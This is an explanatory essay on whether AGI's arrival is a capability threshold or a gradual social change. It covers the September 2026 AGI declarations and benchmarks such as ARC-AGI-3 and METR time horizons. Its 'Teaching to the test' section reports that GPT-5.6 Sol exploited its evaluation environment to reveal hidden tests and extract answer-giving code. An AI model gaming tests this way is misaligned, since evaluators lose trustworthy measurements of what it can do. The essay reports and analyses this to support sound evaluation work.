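# The arrival of AGI: technical threshold or gradual social transition?

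## What it would mean for AGI to arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the broad range of cognitive work that people do, unlike a program built for one job, such as playing chess. Several of the largest AI companies have made building it their goal. They have no agreed test for it, and people inside and outside the companies disagree about whether it would arrive as a laboratory result, a shift in the economy, or a slow change in how people live and work. The dispute became practical in September 2026, when two of the industry's best-known executives said that AGI was here.

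### The declarations of September 2026

On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a new model, GPT-6 Astra. At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, said of the arrival of AGI, "I think it might be about this model," and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

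Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such announcement of the year. He had made the first in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Between the two, on an earnings call in August, he called the milestone senseless and said that AGI already existed for certain tasks. Huang also pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more soon to come online. His claim may still be true, but his obvious interest in it is a reason to ask what the arrival of AGI would require.

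Neither man named a test that would settle the matter. Brockman came closest when he posted that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on it. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

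Brockman was more candid about the difficulty in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI's founders had once imagined a point in time that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all." People have their own definitions, he said, and AGI is "almost this blurry thing". Later he guessed that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would turn out to have crossed "most people's AGI threshold". On that picture, each person has their own threshold, and AGI arrives when most of them have been passed.

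Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had dismissed the term only days earlier. In the first episode of a podcast by the technology journalist Alex Heath, which Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September, he called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", as quoted by Information Age. In January 2025 he had called it "a very sloppy term" and said that some people would call each level of OpenAI's own five-level scale of progress AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. That summer he called it "not a super-useful term", Fortune (2025) reported. On another podcast, according to Windows Central, he conceded that "we never defined that" and suggested that AGI might already have passed unnoticed. Yet at a preview of Astra for important customers, he said he expected the model to invent new things in a way that mattered, and called that "a very AGI-like thing", according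 to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

Altman's complaint and Brockman's welcome are more compatible than they seem, because if nobody has defined what would count as AGI, nobody can show that an announcement of it is wrong. Siegler draws the cynical conclusion that Brockman was using a marketing term for marketing. Rebecca Johnson, a researcher in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, was more careful. She told Information Age that she did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because there is "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. Strictly, that is as much a reason not to confidently deny that Astra has achieved AGI as it is not to confidently claim it.

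### Where the term came from

Defining machine intelligence was a problem before the term "AGI" existed. Alan Turing began his 1950 paper on the subject by replacing the question of what "intelligent" means with a test of whether a person in conversation can tell the machine from a human. Over the following decades, researchers mostly built systems that did one thing, and "AI" came to cover programs that could play backgammon well and do nothing else.

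The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could stand in for human intelligence in industrial and military operations. The term spread only after 2002, when Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind, suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the word, explains that Goertzel also wanted a shared name for a small research community that would set its work apart from "narrow" AI. His loose definition required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system's makers had not foreseen.

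Very little of that is about outperforming people. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He and his colleagues expected machines to pass through it on the way to something greater. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter later dropped the requirement of self-understanding too, and described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Other researchers preferred the term "human-level AI", and one of them, Nils Nilsson, proposed measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Over the years, the definitions shifted from a system's internal workings to its abilities, and then towards its usefulness to employers.

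Musser reports a second shift, the merging of generality with superhuman skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, insists that the two are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, and the basis of today's chatbots) were general but barely articulate. By that standard, he and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, another of the field's pioneers, says that even the much stronger models of 2026 do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Both men know roughly what the models can do and how they came to do it, so they disagree mainly about which properties the term "AGI" refers to.

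### The definition in OpenAI's Charter

The most often quoted definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a short statement of its mission. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Each part of this definition is open to interpretation.

*Highly autonomous* rules out a system that gives excellent answers but needs a person to carry out every step. The term does not specify how long a system must work alone or how often it may ask for help.

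A single model that does everything would satisfy the definition. Because the definition uses the plural "systems", a collection of specialised programs would also satisfy it on a natural reading, even if none of them were general in Goertzel's sense.

To *outperform humans*, a system must do more than match them, but the phrase leaves open which humans it must beat. Beating the average bookkeeper is easier than beating the best one. It is also unclear whether speed counts. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, but did them faster. An employer who pays by the hour might well consider that outperformance.

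Whether machines outperform people at *most* work depends on how work is measured. If they beat people at tasks that fill 60% of all working hours but earn only 40% of all wages, they have passed the mark by hours but not by pay. "Most" also leaves room for more failures than critics of the September announcements allowed. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is very likely right, and such failures would refute a claim that Astra matches every human ability. But they wouldn't show that Astra falls short of the Charter's definition, since a system can fail at many things and still outperform people at most paid work.

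*Economically valuable work* includes plumbing and nursing as well as programming, though people often limit it to cognitive work without saying so. Johnson objects that the phrase contains a value judgement. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and the phrase leaves out care, ethical judgement and democratic reasoning. The amount of work that counts can also shrink as AI advances, because the price of a kind of work tends to fall when machines take it over.

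The definition also doesn't specify who decides whether a system meets it, and "outperform" is ambiguous. It could mean that a system would do a job better than people if given it, or that the system already holds the job and does it better. OpenAI did not settle either point when it launched Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that the results omitted one of the company's own benchmarks of economic work, which is the kind of evidence the Charter's definition requires.

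### Four dates for one system

Throughout the debate, it is unclear whether AGI arrives when a system could do the work or when it does the work. It helps to distinguish four things, each of which can have its own date. A system's *capability* is what it can do when used well, no matter who uses it. Its *release* is the moment when people outside the company that built it can use it. Its *diffusion* is its spread into everyday use by people, firms and public bodies. Its *effects on society* are the changes in output, jobs, politics or daily habits that result from that use.

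GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, shows how far apart a technical advance and its public arrival can be. Brockman told Stratechery that it finished training in about August 2022 and that the staff knew from their first conversations with it that it would change the world. The public got it in March 2023. In between, at the end of November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI's staff saw mostly flaws in that model, and the company had had to pay about 200 testers to use the product before launch. ChatGPT took off anyway, and by September 2026 it had about a billion users. Many people remember its release, the public's first encounter with this kind of AI, as the moment everything changed, but OpenAI already thought the system out of date and had a better one it had not yet released.

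The effects of AI came more slowly than its adoption. Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026) summarises an interview in which Altman recalled expecting GPT-4 to upend the software industry as soon as it came out. Instead, people kept buying from the same companies and working with the same tools. He attributed this to the economy's enormous inertia, which he rather welcomes because it makes the transition smoother. He said that even he, with access to OpenAI's best tools, still copies and pastes by hand and goes through his email the old way.

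Even Astra's release has more than one date. OpenAI first held the model back for extra safety testing because of its skill at breaking into computer systems, which the company rates "Critical". It then gave access to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. Altman told Axios that from now on progress in alignment and safety would set the pace for companies like his. He had also slowed parts of OpenAI's frontier research and delayed a major training run, he told Sources in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. If that continues, the public will probably wait longer to use what laboratories already have. Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system that one could call AGI by the end of 2026, according to the Japanese outlet Ledge.ai in *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026). People who date AGI by capability would then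 say it had arrived when almost nobody had seen it, perhaps many years before the same system had the effects by which others would date it.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether AGI is a technical threshold or a gradual social transition combines at least three questions, and people who seem to disagree about it are often answering different ones.

One question is whether the change comes suddenly. It has to be asked separately for each of the four dates, because capability can jump while diffusion stays slow. The answer also depends on how closely one looks. Brockman, crediting the futurist Ray Kurzweil, thinks progress in computing looks like a smooth exponential from far away and a series of separate breakthroughs up close.

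Another question is whether the concept of AGI has a sharp boundary, so that every system either is or isn't AGI, or a blurred one, like "tall" and "rich". Data on the speed of progress can't answer this, because a quantity can pass through a blurred region in a week or move slowly across an exact line.

The last question is a practical one, whether people should draw a line anyway for a law, a contract or a safety plan. Musser thinks that people who fix an exact boundary do so simply because they have "decided enough is enough". If so, the line is a decision, and we can ask whether it is a good one even if nobody discovered the line in nature.

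Global warming, which jasmi.news uses as an analogy, shows how the three questions can have different answers. The average temperature rises by small fractions of a degree a year, so the change is gradual. "Dangerous warming" has no exact starting temperature, so the concept is blurred. Governments nevertheless adopted 1.5 degrees as a target because they needed something to plan by. People can accept that the change is gradual and the concept blurred but still dispute that a threshold is useful for planning. jasmi.news does so, arguing that talk of a single critical threshold encourages people to keep asking whether they have reached it while the damage builds up unevenly around them.

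Much of the September 2026 dispute looks different once these questions are separated. Siegler complained that nothing would change overnight, which is a point about the speed of social effects and has little bearing on whether Astra's abilities meet some standard. Johnson's complaint was about the boundary. Brockman granted that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but announced the AGI era anyway, so he drew a line while admitting that it was blurred. The episode was close to what jasmi.news predicts in place of a clear arrival: a company declares AGI, people argue online about whether it counts, and the world outside looks much as it did the day before.

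Four views of what AGI's arrival would be have serious defenders. On the first, AGI is a capability threshold, and it arrives when a system reaches a stated level of performance. On the second, it arrives when machines do enough valuable work to visibly change output, profits or wages. On the third, there is no day of arrival, because what matters is the long process in which people and organisations adopt the technology and reorganise around it. On the fourth, arrival depends on institutional readiness, the point at which laws, organisations and public bodies can use such systems, limit their harms and assign responsibility for them.

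## The view that AGI is a technical threshold

People who see AGI as a capability threshold treat it as a property of a machine, like a car's top speed, which is the same whether or not anyone buys the car or any road allows that speed. They say a system either can or can't do the range of cognitive work that people do, regardless of how many firms have adopted it or what has happened to wages.

The case for this view is largely practical. A laboratory can test a model's abilities before releasing it, but nobody can observe its effect on employment until people outside the laboratory use it. About seven months passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its public release. If a model's abilities call for new safeguards, somebody needs to find out before it is released.

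Tests also let people compare systems. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 on this index, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Finally, outsiders can check the results. The evaluation non-profit METR (2026) examined Sol before its release, with access to the model's raw reasoning. METR was not fully independent, because it worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Its evaluation was still more of a check than Brockman's announcement of an AGI era allowed.

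The threshold view is compatible with smooth improvement, because a system can reach a stated level of capability without a sudden jump. But someone has to state the level and say how to tell whether a system has reached it.

### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI". Its rows are levels of performance, or how well a system does a given task compared with people. Its columns are for generality, which they define as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025).

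| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level above zero has a narrow and a general version. The general version covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, according to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). A robot body would make a system more general but isn't required. To place a system, an evaluator chooses the tasks, compares the system with skilled adults on each one, and finds the highest level it reaches on most of them. The evaluator considers only the system's results, not how it produces them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program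 for the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, reports that the chatbots of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI".

The grid lets people say which AGI they mean. Someone who says Astra isn't AGI may mean that it isn't Expert AGI, yet accept that it is Competent AGI. But Morris and colleagues didn't supply a list of tasks, and "most tasks" means little without one. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, and propose five degrees of it instead.

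In March 2026, DeepMind researchers including Morris and Shane Legg addressed the lack of tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

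Their procedure has three steps:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and an independent party should audit both tasks and results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system beats, and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

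Burnell and colleagues don't call a system AGI just because it scores above the sample's median on all ten faculties. They write that even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need more scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. The profiles they show are hypothetical, because there are still few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

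DeepMind's two schemes also compare machines with different groups of people. The grid uses skilled adults as its baseline, while the newer framework uses adults in general. A system could be far better at accounting than the median adult and still far worse than the median accountant.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) is the best-known attempt to quantify AGI. It defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Its co-authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticizing the AI industry.

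Hendrycks and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built over decades by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. Most major individually administered intelligence tests now follow the theory in some form. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from it and give each 10 points. The total is the "AGI score", and 100% means AGI.

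| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability splits further. The ten points for reasoning consist of four for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding other people's mental states, and one each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. Physical skills and specialised professional know-how don't count. Both models are now old (GPT-5 dates from August 2025), so the table reveals little about what AI can do today, but it does show what the scoring can detect. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing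 new memories. It couldn't, for example, recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but they don't fix a set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. That makes the definition harder to game, but it also lets two graders reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related objection that, although Hendrycks and colleagues don't control the underlying theory, which is good for a standard, they still chose how to adapt human tests to machines, weight the abilities and add them up. They concede that other weights would be reasonable.

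The pass mark is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every dimension on the list, and according to the paper, a college degree isn't enough for that. Many well-educated adults would therefore not qualify as generally intelligent by this standard.

### Nine perfect scores and a zero

With the same test results, a system may or may not count as AGI, depending on how its scores are combined. Suppose it scores 100% on nine of the ten abilities and 0% on the last one, storing long-term memories. Its average is (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%, so it counts as AGI if the threshold is an average of at least 90%. It doesn't count if the threshold is at least 90% on every ability, and because its lowest score is 0%, it may seem to have made no progress at all.

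Hendrycks and colleagues raise almost the same example. They say such a system would have a kind of amnesia that severely limits it, and they recommend publishing the full profile along with the total. The example doesn't undermine their definition, because an average can only reach 100% if every ability does. The two rules lead to different conclusions when someone sets a lower pass mark or reads 90% as "nine tenths of the way there".

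Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to find a middle way. The mean and the minimum both belong to a family of averages:

M(p) = ( (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops from 58% (a point above Hendrycks and colleagues' total) to 24%. The imaginary system with nine perfect scores would get a little under 40%.

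These figures need some caution because the results for GPT-5 partly depend on the size of the small positive number that Fourati substitutes for zero scores. Without this substitution, a single zero would make the whole result zero at p = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean and multiplies the scores together. The reason for penalising gaps is more convincing than the exact numbers. Abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory, so a severe weakness in one can limit the rest.

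*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) has a stricter rule. It sets a separate threshold for each family of tests, such as reasoning or tool use. A system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family clears that family's threshold.

Judging a system by its lowest score fits the word "general" better than judging it by its mean score, but it makes the result depend heavily on what is on the list. One of the hundred points in the Hendrycks definition is for moving a mouse pointer quickly, for example by drawing circles for 20 seconds. A system that could do everything else would score 99% and strictly wouldn't be AGI, but I doubt anyone would delay an announcement for that reason.

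### Ten difficult tasks

Marcus and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, skipped the theory of intelligence and listed ten things for AI to do. They drew up the list for a bet about where AI would be at the end of 2027. The tasks are:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists, and answer questions about it
- do the same with a new novel
- write engaging short biographies without making anything up
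- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

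AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that completing eight tasks from a list of ten would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus pointed to the list when he responded to Huang's declaration in September.

The test is easy to understand and covers very different kinds of work, but it is extremely hard. Three of the tasks (the prize-worthy books, screenplays and discoveries) are beyond nearly everyone, and a system that fails all three can score at most seven. Passing therefore requires at least one achievement that almost no human could match. That is fine if the test is meant as evidence, because a system that passes is very likely general. But failing is much weaker evidence, because a system that fails could still be as capable as most people.

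The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published its comparison on 10 September, a week after Astra's launch. Brockman and Huang had offered no test, so the society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. These range from Turing's conversation test to the "coffee test" of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

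The society found evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence, but on others nobody had tested Astra. It had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's test and for the Lovelace test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain. The available results were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. The society concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

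It also raised the question of which system's abilities count. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a stronger internal model had generated the proof and Astra had then formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the society wrote. Discovering something and translating a proof are separate items on the Marcus-Brundage list, and here two different systems attempted them. A company's models could together build an impressive record without any one of them being general.

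### Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman's best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, and François Chollet, the AI researcher who started the ARC series, would agree that most other benchmarks are poor evidence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that they measure skill rather than intelligence, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the series, therefore defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do.

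ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The AI has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and then plan its moves. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and did not select them for skill at puzzles. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

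ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main scores, each from a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. On the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only what it wrote in its notes. It scored 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. The other harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long conversations, and with it Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000. Both scores are far higher than those from the spring of 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

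OpenAI had been arguing since July that the standard harness understated its models' abilities. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the higher scores to settings that retain reasoning and condense conversations. OpenAI has a point, since people who use Astra get these features, and few would test a person's intelligence by wiping their train of thought after every move. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, though they admit that this has an awkward result: a model seems to become more intelligent when someone improves the software around it. ARC Prize, however, wants a like-for-like comparison and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness. Astra would pass on one harness and fail on the other if the pass mark were anywhere between 63% and 99%.

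With its reasoning preserved, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

Even so, ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, which is consistent with its statement at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not be proof. The games are small, their rules never vary at random, and each has a definite goal, unlike most of life. The test is also better at ruling out AGI than at confirming it, because a machine that fails at something ordinary people can do lacks some ability they have, while one that succeeds may still lack others.

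### How long a task, and how reliably

METR measures capability in a unit that is easier to picture: the time a task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success as tasks get longer. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them, which is usually much less.

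The curve has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls off. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR figures that put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a k of about 0.8. If the same curve held up to 99% reliability, the horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks.

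Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% made GPT-5's horizon more than five times shorter. METR says that the trends at the two levels are very similar, so newer models, including Astra, probably show a large drop as well. An employer would care a lot about the difference, because an assistant that fails half the time needs someone to check everything it does.

The choice makes less difference to the date at which AI reaches a given threshold. The horizon has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, AI closes a fivefold gap in roughly ten months. While growth is this fast, defenders of a threshold can admit that the exact line is arbitrary but argue that moving it changes the date by months rather than decades.

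The measurements are least reliable for the most capable models. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR says horizons above 16 hours on this set are unreliable. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

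Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

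In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The rapid growth is clearest where a computer can check the answer, which isn't possible for much of the work in any definition of AGI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, estimated from benchmark scores, with OpenAI's results on its own researchers' tasks. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times longer.

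### Did AGI arrive with the first chatbots?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who declared in 2023 that AGI was already here, also treat it as a property of the system. They noted that the language models of the time could discuss almost any topic, do many kinds of task in many languages, and follow instructions for tasks they hadn't been specifically trained to do. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was feeble by modern standards, but later computers were better versions of the same kind of machine.

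"Levels of AGI" comes close to agreeing with them. It classified the chatbots of 2024 as "Emerging AGI", its lowest level of general AI. The remaining dispute is whether systems at that level should be called AGI.

I think the comparison with ENIAC hides the fact that GPT-4 lacked some abilities entirely, as well as being weak in others. A slow general-purpose computer can finish any calculation that a fast one can, given enough time and storage. But GPT-4 scored zero on storing new memories, and more time would not have let it remember yesterday's conversation.

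Joscha Bach replied that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet first. His objection conflicts with the rule in both DeepMind schemes that only results count, and is closer to ARC Prize's definition, which includes efficiency. Astra learned unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than a typical person, which partly answers Bach. But ARC Prize counts only the actions taken inside a game, not the vast amount of text used to train the model, so someone who shares Bach's view can accept the result and still object.

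Ben Goertzel's early definition also required more than breadth, because a system had to learn to solve unforeseen problems. A model can know about many subjects simply because its makers trained it on them. Goertzel's remark that Astra did only things he could do himself, but faster, is a weaker objection. Hendrycks and colleagues require only the abilities of a well-educated adult such as Goertzel, so the evidence against Astra would be things he can do that it can't.

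### Teaching to the test

An old complaint about benchmarks is that developers train their models to pass them. *How to game the METR plot* describes how a developer might do this with METR's tasks. Many of the tasks come from a collection with published descriptions, and in one important range of task lengths, a good share are cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its model on such contests could lengthen the model's time horizon without making it better at anything else.

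Models also cheat on tests without anyone planning it. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the test environment to reveal hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

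Defenders of testing have sensible answers. Burnell and colleagues want private questions and independent audits. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or asking similar ones to see whether the score drops. They also say that solving a dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient for mastering the task it tests. METR has people review suspicious runs and rescore them. ARC Prize builds games that a model can't have seen before, and is now on its third generation of tests.

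New tests are open to the complaint that the threshold moves whenever a machine reaches it. This is partly unfair. Universities write new exam papers every year without changing what a degree requires, and ARC Prize has likewise replaced its tests while aiming at the same ability. But examiners have a good idea of how hard a new paper is. It is less clear how ARC-AGI-3 compares in difficulty with earlier versions, because it measures things they didn't, such as exploration and setting goals. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which most people would struggle to demonstrate in an exam.

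### Uneven abilities

Researchers call AI's abilities "jagged" because a system can be far better than people at one task and fail at another that people find easy. Lee reports that Astra led Epoch's index for mathematics with a record 170 but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Critics say that if abilities are this uneven, there is no single level for a system as a whole to reach.

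Defenders reply that this is a reason to measure more carefully. A profile of ten abilities shows where a system is weak, and requiring all ten prevents strength in some from making up for weakness in others. Hendrycks and colleagues think that much apparent generality comes from "capability contortions", workarounds that make a system seem more complete than it is. For example, a model with no lasting memory can keep an entire project in its working memory, but this uses a lot of computing power and breaks down when a job takes weeks. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. Testing each ability separately can expose these workarounds.

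That answers the objection to measuring jagged systems, but it leaves open how well the measurements reflect performance at work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met its standard for an employee. Burnell and colleagues accept that tests of cognition can't replace trials on whole jobs, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

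Another drawback of requiring every ability is that a system's weakest ability determines when it counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI, including systems that can engineer a pandemic, attack a power grid or carry out AI research without human help. None of these needs a good ear for rhythm or quick reactions, which their definition also tests. A system may therefore be dangerous, or very profitable, for years before it passes every test.

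## The view that AGI shows in economic output

On the second view, a system that took over much of the world's paid work would mark the arrival of AGI, even if it failed several tests of cognition. People who hold this view look at completed work, payrolls and national accounts, and treat test scores as forecasts at best.

One reason to look for AGI in economic output is that paid work is harder to fake than an exam. Exam writers have to guess which questions stand in for real ability, and a developer can train a model on similar ones. A client who orders a floor plan has no stake in any theory of intelligence and will refuse to pay if a wall is in the wrong place. If a model satisfied thousands of such clients, in trades its makers had never considered, it would be hard to dismiss it as merely good at tests.

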